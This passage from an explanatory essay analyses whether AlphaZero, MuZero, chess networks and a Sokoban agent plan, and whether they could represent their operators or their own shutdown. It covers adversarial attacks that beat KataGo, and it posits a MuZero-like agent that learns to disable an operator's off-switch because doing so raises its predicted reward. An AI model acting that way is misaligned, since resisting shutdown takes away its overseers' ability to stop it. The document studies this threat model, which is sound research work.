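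More search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and the reason may be that the search averages the network's evaluations. Silver and colleagues had argued that averaging over many positions cancels out the network's errors. That works when some evaluations are too high and others too low. But if the network overrates every position in which its ring is in danger, the average will also be too high, and the search will detect the danger only when the capture is close enough for it to reach.

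KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The new version soon beat the original attacker. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

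- **More training on cyclic positions.** A new attacker won 56% of games against KataGo's version of May 2024, even at 65,536 simulations per move. Another found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games against an earlier version at 512 simulations.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** KataGo trained against each new attacker in turn and learned to beat it. The last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. A fresh attacker won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096.
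- **A different kind of network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. An attacker beat the new program in 78% of games at 65,536 simulations.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a known attack is fairly easy but defending against new ones is not. They suspect that self-play causes this weakness, because a program has little incentive to explore the positions these attacks exploit when its opponent chooses moves the same way it does.

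KataGo still plans when it faces these attacks. It compares the consequences of its moves as it does in any other game, and its model of the rules is perfect, but it misjudges how good the resulting positions are. The attacks do limit what we can predict from knowing that a system plans. In ordinary games, we can reliably predict that KataGo will find a winning move if there is one, but that prediction is a bad one here.

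### Why the tree cannot contain a power cut

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of each game as a program that takes a legal position and a legal move and returns the next position. The search starts from the current position on the board and creates every other position by applying the rules to one already in the tree. Every position in the tree is therefore legal, however long the search runs. Chess moves and positions don't represent events outside the game, such as a power cut or an operator's decision to stop the program, so the tree can't include them.

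In chess, the input to AlphaZero's network lists the pieces in the last eight positions, whose turn it is, castling rights, repetitions and two move counters, but nothing about the computer. The network's output can only move pieces. It covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probability of every illegal one to zero.

AlphaZero's search tree can leave out even events that end its own games early. In its matches, AlphaZero resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%, but resigning was a separate rule, not a move the search could consider. The time limit, also set from outside, determined how long the search ran, but the network received no information about it. If someone cut the power halfway through a search and later restarted the program from the same position, it would search as if it had never been interrupted.

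AIXI could at least learn that pulling a certain plug would stop its rewards. No training could teach AlphaZero this, because it has no way to represent a plug. This argument depends on AlphaZero being given the rules, so it doesn't directly apply to MuZero, which learns its own model.

### AlphaZero and the four questions

AlphaZero chooses actions based on their predicted consequences, so it clearly meets Carlsmith's standard for agentic planning. Its only objective is to win the current game.

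AlphaZero's model of the world covers one board game, and the rules in it are exact. Its value estimates are learned and usually excellent, but KataGo's defeats show that such estimates can be badly wrong in positions that self-play rarely produces.

The model includes AlphaZero only as the player of one colour, and other agents only as an opponent that chooses moves the way AlphaZero does. It doesn't include the people who run the program.

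AlphaZero's plans include nothing about power in the real world. Within chess, it represents things that resemble power, such as extra pieces and mobility, and pursues them when they help it win. More computing power would also help, since a longer search usually finds better moves. But AlphaZero's model cannot express Carlsmith's question about what would happen with more computing power, because no sequence of chess moves leads to a faster computer.

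## MuZero: tree search in a learned model

AlphaZero's search can only consider board positions, because it generates them using rules that programmers wrote. DeepMind's next system, MuZero, has no such rules and instead learns its own model from experience. The same method works for Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games. Nothing in MuZero's code prevents the model from including the computer it runs on or the people in charge of it. Whether it does depends on what MuZero observes and what it is trained to predict.

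### Three learned functions

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) built MuZero from three functions, all of them neural networks:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function, h, turns the observations so far into a latent state, s⁰, a list of numbers that represents the current situation. The dynamics function, g, takes a latent state and an imagined action, aᵏ, and outputs a predicted reward, rᵏ, and the next latent state, sᵏ. Like AlphaZero's network, the prediction function, f, outputs action probabilities, pᵏ, and a value, vᵏ, but it computes them from a latent state. The superscript k is the number of imagined steps into the future.

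In practice h receives only recent history, which for Atari is the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions. The screens contain about 880,000 colour values, and the latent state has 9,216 numbers.

The search works as AlphaZero's does, with latent states in place of board positions. It starts from s⁰ and runs g once and f once for each new node it adds to the tree. Because Atari games award points along the way, the average for each action includes the predicted rewards on the path as well as the value at the end. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away has about 5% of its full weight. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

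MuZero receives a list of the legal moves in the current position, but not in the positions it imagines during search. The network soon learns to give illegal moves a low probability, since they never occur in its games. The search also receives no signal when an imagined game ends. The model is trained to predict that nothing changes after a game ends, so a branch can continue past checkmate with the same predicted winner.

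### What the training rewards

MuZero plays games and records its observations, actions and rewards, along with the results of its searches. Training picks a moment t in a recorded game, computes s⁰, and then applies g five times, using the actions that MuZero actually took. After each step, it compares the three predictions with the record:

loss = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

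The sum runs from k = 0 to 5, and lʳ, lᵛ and lᵖ measure how far the predicted reward, value and action probabilities are from their targets. The reward target, u, is the real reward. The target for the action probabilities, π, is the proportion of visits the search gave each action. The value target, z, is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows them. The last term penalizes large weights, as in AlphaZero.

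Suppose the agent fires at a ship and scores 100 points three steps later, but the model predicted only 20. Training on this error changes the weights of g, which ran three times to reach that prediction, and of h, which produced the starting state. If knowing the ship's distance would have improved the prediction, training pushes h to include the distance in s⁰ and g to carry it forward. Training does not push the model to keep details that don't improve its reward, value or policy predictions.

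No part of the loss compares the latent state with the board or screen, so it doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw what the agent saw or match the true state of the game. As Schrittwieser and colleagues put it, the agent can invent whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning.

With its learned model, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Atari, it outscored R2D2, the best earlier agent, in 42 of the 57 games. But it averaged zero points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for a human tester. Rewards in that game are few and hard to reach. If an agent never finds a reward, a model that predicts zero everywhere fits the reward and value targets perfectly, even if it represents little of the game.

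### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal account of what such a model has to get right. Their definition uses the Bellman update, which estimates how good a situation is by looking one step ahead:

(Tv)(s) = average of [ r + γ v(s′) ]

Here v is any function that assigns numbers to situations, r is the next reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ is the discount factor (0.997 in MuZero's Atari games). The average is over the actions a policy might take and their possible results. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them, even if the models differ in every other way.

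Suppose a room has two doors and a lamp. The left door always gives a reward of 1 and the right door always gives 0. The lamp is sometimes red and sometimes green, but its colour has no effect. A model that has to predict the next image must distinguish the red room from the green one. MuZero's model may give both rooms the same latent state, because any sequence of actions earns the same reward in either. If the doors' rewards were swapped when the lamp was red, a model that merged the rooms would predict rewards incorrectly. With the two colours equally common, it would predict 0.5 for each door, when the true rewards are always 1 and 0.

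*Proper Value Equivalence*, by Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), proves a general version of this. If some feature of the situation never affects value, a model can give that feature any behaviour and still support perfect planning. In the first room, the model's lamp could turn blue or vanish. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss lowers an upper limit on the model's error, counting only errors that affect value. The theory identifies which details a model can safely ignore, but a trained network may keep some of them by accident and may fail to learn details that matter.

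### How accurate the learned model is

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the learned model in Go by having the trained program run longer searches. It had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, yet it matched AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect model, in searches of up to ten seconds. In Atari, scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations per search.

A harder test is whether the model can accurately predict the rewards of behaviour unlike the behaviour it learned from. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the sequence earned. The model was very accurate over a step or two of the agent's usual behaviour, but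 its errors were larger for longer sequences and for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training gave very inaccurate predictions for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

He and colleagues then removed the learned action probabilities that normally guide the search, so that it explored all actions evenly. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the learned values with random play inside the model. Search then failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. In the pole task it had some success, but much less than the same search with a perfect model. With the action probabilities restored, search improved on the policy alone in both control tasks, though not in Breakout. These probabilities point the search towards promising moves, as in AlphaZero, and also keep it among familiar actions, where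 the model is more reliable.

MuZero's learned value estimates are a weak component, as is its learned model. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) gave trained MuZero agents a perfect simulator and had them try every action equally. The agents' performance still collapsed, because their value estimates were poor in situations they would normally avoid.

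In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined the latent states of agents trained on 9×9 Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, and three Atari games. They added a decoder, a network trained to reconstruct the board or screen from the latent state. In the board games, the reconstructions stayed clear for several imagined steps but were blurry by the twentieth. In Atari, they got worse faster. In Breakout, the decoder couldn't draw the ball even on the current screen, but the latent state may still have contained it. The agent averaged about 359 points, which would be hard to do without tracking the ball, and a decoder can miss something so small with little increase in its error.

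Search helps even though errors grow with depth, which Guei and colleagues attribute to the search averaging many estimates. In Go, the values of imagined positions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so an average over 15 steps had a much smaller error than a single estimate. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors tended to be in the same direction, but they stayed within a limited range. KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack show how averaging can fail.

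Larger searches made Guei and colleagues' agents stronger in both board games but did not affect performance in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors from deep in the tree built up.

Random events cause another problem. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that a loss like MuZero's can favour the wrong model when the model's predictions are random. Suppose a coin flip leads to a situation worth 0 or one worth 1. A model that also predicts 0 or 1 at random will be wrong half the time, for an average squared error of 0.5. A model that always predicts a situation worth 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, although no such situation exists. Voelcker and colleagues propose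 a correction. The original MuZero makes no random predictions, since g always gives the same output for the same input. Voelcker and colleagues show that such a model can still predict average values correctly one step ahead, even when events are random.

### Planning in training and in play

Hamrick and colleagues also asked where MuZero benefits from its search. They tested variants of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, robot control and 9×9 Go. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

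| Where the agent used the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, when it produced better targets and led the agent into more useful situations. After training, it helped much only in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-jointed arm. Looking two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban.

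In most of these tasks, then, MuZero depends mainly on amortized planning. It still plans when it acts, by running a search before every action, but it would behave much the same with the search switched off, so someone watching it play could hardly tell.

Search also did little to help agents in unfamiliar places. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Ms. Pacman and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model raised scores very slightly, up to about 125 simulations, and then lowered them. A perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still scored far below what they would have scored if trained on the new mazes.

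### Why the model leaves out the machine

MuZero's only inputs are the board or screen and its own past actions. If a technician reaches for the power cable of the computer running MuZero and these inputs don't change, the representation function h must output the same latent state as it would without the technician, no matter how MuZero is trained.

Even if a camera showed the technician, the loss for Go or Atari would not train the network to represent that person. Game points determine the reward and value targets. The target for the action probabilities does concern MuZero itself, because it comes from MuZero's own search. The model therefore learns to predict the results of its own search in imagined situations. But that search covers only the game, so the prediction requires no facts about hardware or people.

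MuZero would not learn anything from real power cuts either. In board games, it sends each game to the training program only after the game is finished, so a game interrupted by a power cut would never be used for training. In Atari, it sends sections of 200 moves at a time. The last complete section before a power cut could reach the training program, but it would contain no sign that the machine then shut down.

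For training to push a model like MuZero's to represent an event, three conditions have to hold:

1. **The event is observable.** Something in the agent's recorded input differs when the event is happening or about to happen.
2. **It varies during training.** It happens in some episodes and not in others.
3. **It affects reward.** The agent earns more or less because of it.

The room with the lamp can meet all three. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step for ten steps, but in one episode out of ten the lamp is red, and an operator will switch the machine off after two steps. The episode is worth 10 when the lamp is green and 2 when it is red. A model that merges the two cases does best on average by predicting 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 for both, which is 7.2 too high whenever the lamp is red. Training pushes the model to distinguish the cases because doing so removes this error. If the lamp were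 hidden, the model couldn't distinguish them. If it were red in every episode, a constant prediction of 2 would be correct. If the operator never switched the machine off, the colour wouldn't matter.

In Ms. Pacman, being caught by a ghost meets all three conditions, so MuZero benefits from modeling its character's death. MuZero's own shutdown meets none of them. The closest equivalent in Atari is a time limit that ends every game after 30 minutes. The limit can lower the agent's score, but the input includes no clock, and the last 32 screens usually give little sign of how long a game has lasted.

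Even with all three conditions met, the model may learn little about shutdown. If being switched off and losing a last life both mean that no more reward will come, the model may give them the same latent state. It would have to tell them apart if the agent could prevent one of them. If pressing a button in the room disabled the operator's switch, an accurate model would predict more reward after the button press, and the search would choose to press it without any built-in wish to survive. Experimenters can create this situation by putting an off-switch inside a game world.

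The third condition is specific to losses like MuZero's. If a model is also trained to reconstruct its observations, as in Guei and colleagues' agents, training encourages it to represent a technician who appears in those observations, even if the technician never affects reward.

### Would a broader environment be enough?

As far as the basic design goes, MuZero's model is narrow only because its environment is narrow. If the same three functions controlled a robot whose camera showed its operators, and the operators sometimes switched it off and so ended its reward, the loss would favour a model that included them, at least as things that affect reward.

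The theory also gives the reply some support. Grimm and colleagues' 2020 paper shows that as the set of policies and functions grows, fewer models are value equivalent to the real environment, until only a perfect model remains. But those functions can be unrelated to the agent's task. Their 2021 paper shows that when only the task's own values count, many different models can remain acceptable even if the set includes every policy. More varied behaviour therefore won't force the model to represent an irrelevant lamp unless the lamp starts to affect reward.

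Training a model on more games doesn't necessarily teach it about anything outside them. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes ScaleZero, a successor to MuZero that trains a single model on 26 Atari games. The model has to represent a much greater variety of screens and rules, but none of the games includes the computer or its operators. Other recent work changes how the model is organised without giving the agent anything new to observe outside the game. The agent in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) divides the latent state into slots for separate objects. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lets the model jump ahead by several actions at once, which raised the average score on 26 Atari games from 923% to 1,054% of the human level.

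Some of MuZero's limits come from the algorithm and would remain in a broader world. Its model can't represent two possible outcomes of the same action as separate branches. If an operator might or might not switch the robot off, the dynamics function g must predict a single next state to represent both outcomes. The model also works from a short window of recent observations, and its predictions get worse deeper in the search.

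He and colleagues' results suggest a further obstacle to plans for gaining power. The model is least accurate for actions the agent has rarely or never taken, such as disabling an off-switch for the first time, and the search seldom explores them. An agent like MuZero would be more likely to learn to disable the switch by repeatedly doing so by chance in training than by working it out in advance. Models that generalize better could weaken this obstacle.

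### MuZero and the four questions

MuZero chooses its actions by their predicted consequences, so it meets Carlsmith's standard for agentic planning. Its objective is the result of a board game or the score in a video game. Search at decision time is crucial in Go but adds little in most of the Atari games and control tasks researchers have tested.

MuZero's model covers one game, or 26 in the case of ScaleZero. Within a game, training pushes the model to represent only what helps predict reward, value and the search's choices. The model is most accurate for the situations and actions that MuZero encounters often.

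MuZero's learned model includes MuZero as the player and can predict the moves MuZero's search would favour. It doesn't include the computer MuZero runs on or the people who run it. AlphaZero can't include them because it plans with fixed rules, while MuZero's model leaves them out because no observation or reward would lead it to represent them.

MuZero will collect extra lives or capture territory when its model predicts a better result, but its plans do not include real-world power. It cannot consider, for example, what more computing power would do for it. More computing power might even hurt it in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, where Guei and colleagues' agents scored lower when they searched for longer.

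## Chess networks that play without search

MuZero searches before every move, although in most of the tasks researchers have tested, it would do almost as well without searching. Some chess networks have no search program. They take in a position, process it through a fixed number of layers and output a move or a score, and the best of them play better than nearly all people. Nobody wrote a planner into these networks, so we can't tell from their code whether they plan.

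### Two networks trained on search

The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, with 270 million weights in 16 layers. Its training data contained 15.3 billion pairs, each made up of a position and a legal move. For each pair, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning after that move. The network plays the move that it predicts has the highest chance of winning.

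Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero that normally combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. Most research on the network alone has used T82, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. Its developers trained it on games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself with search (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*). T82 has the same kinds of outputs and training targets as AlphaZero. It can choose a move in a single run by taking the one to which it assigns the highest probability.

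Both networks are therefore examples of amortized planning. Ruoss and colleagues compared them with engines that search, in a tournament and on 10,000 chess puzzles:

| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 270-million-weight transformer | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's network, one run per move | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 simulations per move | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero's network, one run per move | 1,777 | 56.1% |
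| AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

In fast games on the website Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. One likely reason is that the transformer is bad at finishing won games, and programs play on in lost positions where people would resign. Its training data gave every forced win a value of 100%, so checkmate in five moves scores the same as checkmate in three. The transformer also has no record of its earlier moves, so it can start on one way of winning, switch to another, and end up with a draw. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all scored above 99%.

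*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 2,374 for a newer Leela network that runs once per move, compared with 2,299 for Ruoss and colleagues' transformer on the same scale. The Leela network reached 2,466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move and a program picked the move with the best evaluation. With full search, versions of Leela that use this design have won several computer tournaments ahead of Stockfish.

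### Stored results or look-ahead

Memorized positions can't explain this play, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the transformer's training data. The weights may store the results of past searches as a huge collection of general patterns that link features of a position to moves that usually work there. Or training may have produced look-ahead inside the network, so that some layers work out likely future moves and later layers use them to choose the current one. A network could also do both.

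Good moves alone don't show which of these explanations is correct. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) describe a Leela-type network that picks the right move at each of White's turns in Nigel Short's famous game against Jan Timman, as Short marches his king up the board. They take this as a sign of long-term planning. But the network received each position separately, so it could have favoured each king move without computing where the king would end up.

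The explanations lead to different predictions about unfamiliar positions. A network that relies on patterns should play badly where those patterns are misleading, even if the solution is short, while one that looks ahead should still find short forced wins in strange positions, as long as the pieces move in the usual way.

The two explanations also differ on whether extra computation should help. Look-ahead should improve with more steps, as tree search does, whereas a stored answer doesn't improve with more time. This is hard to test here, because each network has a fixed number of layers and can't do extra computation on a difficult position. Ruoss and colleagues did train small networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of weights. With two layers they solved 54.7% of puzzles, with 16 layers 81.3%, and with 32 layers 79.5%. This result fits both explanations, because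 look-ahead and recognizing complicated patterns both need several layers in a row.

The best evidence on unfamiliar positions comes from Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a transformer of the same size to predict Stockfish's best move, after removing from the training data every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. On puzzles with such positions, the network picked Stockfish's top move 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on familiar puzzles. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it still made legal moves 90% of the time but picked Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time.

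Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games against weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished above level 2 of Stockfish's 20 skill levels in ordinary chess, but below level 1 in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. Stockfish searches the same way in both games, so the shuffle does little to weaken its play. Against the people and programs on Lichess, the network's rating was about the same in both games, possibly because people also rely on openings they remember.

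In a variant called Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. A version of Stockfish with the Horde rules built in could search for ways to reach this new goal, but the transformer's input did not include the change. The transformer finished last, though it won 107 of its 500 games.

These results suggest that the network's knowledge of how pieces move generalizes better than its strategy does, as expected if it relies on stored patterns. They are only weak evidence against look-ahead, because a network that looks ahead must still evaluate the positions it reaches, and this one learned to do so from ordinary chess. It was also a fairly weak player, with a Lichess rating of about 1,550.

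### Future moves inside Leela's network

Jenner and colleagues searched T82's internal activity for look-ahead. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line, they kept those where look-ahead was most likely to matter. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, since simple patterns might then be enough to solve it. They also required that Leela give each of those moves at least 50%, and that the small network give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability. About 22,500 puzzles remained. Many involve a sacrifice, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the square the solver has just moved to.

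In one puzzle, Black's king is in the corner on h8, and White's queen stops it from moving to g8. White sacrifices a knight on g6. Black's only legal reply is to take it with a pawn, which opens the file in front of the king. White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate on the third move, counting both players' turns. If the network looks ahead, the rook's move to h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

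Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares at every layer, so researchers can alter one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly changed board where the knight move no longer works. They used a technique called activation patching, copying the numbers for one square at one layer from the second run into the first, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the knight move. They picked board changes that altered Leela's choice but barely affected the small network, so that the difference between the boards would be subtle.

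In this example, the changed square is h6, which lies between h4 and the black king. In the early layers, copying the numbers for h6 has the largest effect, because the boards differ only there. In the middle layers, copying those for h4 has the largest effect. The two boards are identical at h4, so the numbers there must contain something the network has calculated from the rest of the board. In the late layers, the largest effect comes from g6, where the knight lands.

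The pattern held across the whole set of puzzles. The researchers measured each effect as a fall in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's landing square and the changed square, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

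Squares exchange information through attention heads. Each head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers that set how much information each square takes from every other. Of Leela's 360 heads, one labelled L12H12 had by far the largest effect. It often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (in the example, from h4 to g6). Setting the one number that controls this transfer to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

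Other heads each follow the moves of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with solutions longer than three moves, they took the heads for the type of piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where that piece lands. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads partly to work out what a piece could do after a future move.

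The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move's landing square from the network's activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. The probe shows that the information is present in the network's activity, and the other experiments show that the network uses it. None of them shows the network comparing several lines of play, so in a 2024 post with the same title as the paper, Jenner calls the behaviour look-ahead rather than search.

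### The case for pattern recognition

In the LessWrong forum exchange *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, a critic argued that all of this fits a network that has learned patterns several moves long. It might learn that moving a knight to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the file in front of the king. To apply the pattern, the network would have to register that the rook can reach h4, so h4 would matter and a probe could find the rook's move. The critic says the issue is how the network got that information. A general procedure would play through the moves, assess the result, and work in positions unlike any in training.

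Jenner replied that the difference is one of degree. A network could learn the knight pattern for those exact squares, or a slightly more general version that works elsewhere on the board. As the patterns become more general, it gets harder to say how they differ from look-ahead.

The critic then tested Leela's network on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with only one winning move. Such problems tend to look unlike ordinary games. The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. It solved longer checkmates more often than shorter ones, although longer ones should be harder to find by calculating. It also put White's chance of winning at only about 40% in the problems it solved, against 30% in those it missed, and this estimate fell towards zero when White had far fewer pieces than Black. A person who had seen the mate would be almost certain of winning. The critic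 concluded that calculation explains little of Leela's strength, but accepted that the network might sometimes look ahead.

Jenner thought these problems were so hard that Leela often found the first move because it looked natural, without detecting why it won. The original study had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that the small network could solve. But Jenner agreed that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the weights to store knowledge and patterns. In the AXRP podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner added that some of the selected puzzles showed no effect. Jenner guessed that Leela always looks ahead to some extent, but that this often makes no difference because simpler patterns already give the answer.

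The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. The patching results are hard to explain unless future moves influence Leela's choice of its current move, but the critic's results make it unlikely that Leela finds most of its moves this way.

### Longer lines and overruled solutions

Later work on the same network found that its look-ahead extends further and covers more than one line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports traces of the fifth move and faint traces of the seventh, which are the solver's third and fourth moves. L12H12 responded to similar sequences of captures whether they came early or late in a line, which suggests a mechanism more general than a list of memorized tactics. But the effects varied greatly with the type of puzzle, and L12H12 mattered most in lines that end in checkmate.

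Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about half. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other. The 2024 study had not shown this kind of comparison. Even so, Cruz couldn't determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

The look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. Its rating rose from 1,117 to 2,268 over the last three layers, but in many puzzles a middle layer had the correct move and the final output was wrong. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" using nearly the same filters as the 2024 study, then repeated its experiments. They still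 found signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

Most forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they altered the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The training objective did not cause the mistakes, because the search that produces Leela's training targets put 93% of its visits on the correct move in these positions. The network's value output also rated the position after the correct move above the position after its chosen move in 97% of cases, so comparing the two moves one step ahead would usually have corrected the mistake.

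### Is this close enough to planning?

Under Carlsmith's standard, a system must work enough like a planner for the same predictions about its behaviour to hold. Leela's network comes fairly close to meeting this standard in short tactical sequences. It represents its own later moves, its first move depends on them, and Cruz's results suggest that it compares different lines. Jenner doubts that the network contains an explicit goal that someone could replace, but Carlsmith doesn't require one.

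However, the predictions hold only in a narrow range of positions. The evidence covers at most about four of the solver's own moves, and it comes from puzzles chosen because they were likely to involve look-ahead. Even in such puzzles, Leela's network fails in thousands of cases to play a win it had already found, which we would expect a planner to play. In these cases the right move is present in earlier layers and later layers override it, whereas KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because its search misjudges positions. The network is best described as planning weakly in forcing positions and relying on learned patterns in most others.

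The evidence that Ruoss and colleagues' transformer looks ahead is weaker still. Jenner and colleagues point out that it might, because it resembles Leela's network in design and strength, but they didn't test it. The transformer tends to switch between ways to win, which suggests that it often hasn't planned a particular sequence of moves. Researchers have found fuller evidence of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, and that network can also use extra computing time.

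### Chess networks and the four questions

Leela's network chooses some moves partly by predicting their consequences a few moves ahead. It is unknown whether Ruoss and colleagues' transformer does the same. Both networks learned from the results of earlier searches.

These networks' knowledge of the world covers chess positions, how pieces move and which moves tend to win. Unlike AlphaZero, they have no separate program that applies the rules, so any predictions they make about future positions come from their weights. Those predictions are less exact than a search tree and extend fewer moves ahead.

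Each network represents itself only as the side to move and other agents only as the opponent. Neither the networks' input nor what they learned to predict includes the people who run them.

Real-world power has no role in how these networks choose moves. Unlike AlphaZero, they would not even play better with more computing power, because each network does the same amount of calculation for every position.

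## A Sokoban agent that learned to plan without a built-in model

Unlike the chess networks, a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban can take extra time over a decision, and it solves more puzzles when it does. Its designers gave it no search program or environment model, but researchers have found plans inside it, changed them, and worked out much of how it makes them. This makes it a much clearer case of learned planning than Leela's network.

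### Why wrong pushes are permanent

In Sokoban, the player moves one square at a time around a grid of walls and floor, and has to push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, and has to stand to the right of a box to push it left, so a box against the right-hand wall can never leave that wall. A box in a corner can never move again, so the level is lost unless that corner is a target.

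The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 × 8 squares, and the agent has about 120 moves. It gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, gets 10 for finishing the level, and receives a small penalty for every move. An agent that seeks only the immediate reward for each box can fail, because pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target may block the only way to the others.

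### Several passes for every move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the network. It is recurrent, meaning that it has a memory that carries over from one move to the next. The version in most later studies has three layers of memory. Each layer is laid out like the board, with a separate list of numbers for every square. The network updates this memory three times before each move:

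sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), xₜ), xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current board, sₜ₋₁ is the memory from the previous move, and f is one pass through the three layers. The last part of the network turns sₜ into a probability for each move and an estimate of the reward to come. No part of the network outputs a predicted board. Training uses a refinement of the REINFORCE rule, which makes an action more likely if the reward that followed was higher than the network had estimated, and less likely if it was lower.

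After training on 900,000 levels, the network solved 99% of new levels of standard difficulty. Two designs with built-in planning solved fewer. One, which simulates future moves with a learned model, solved 84%, and the other, whose structure mirrors a standard planning algorithm, solved 56%. With seven boxes on the board, the performance of Guez and colleagues' network fell by only 3.5%.

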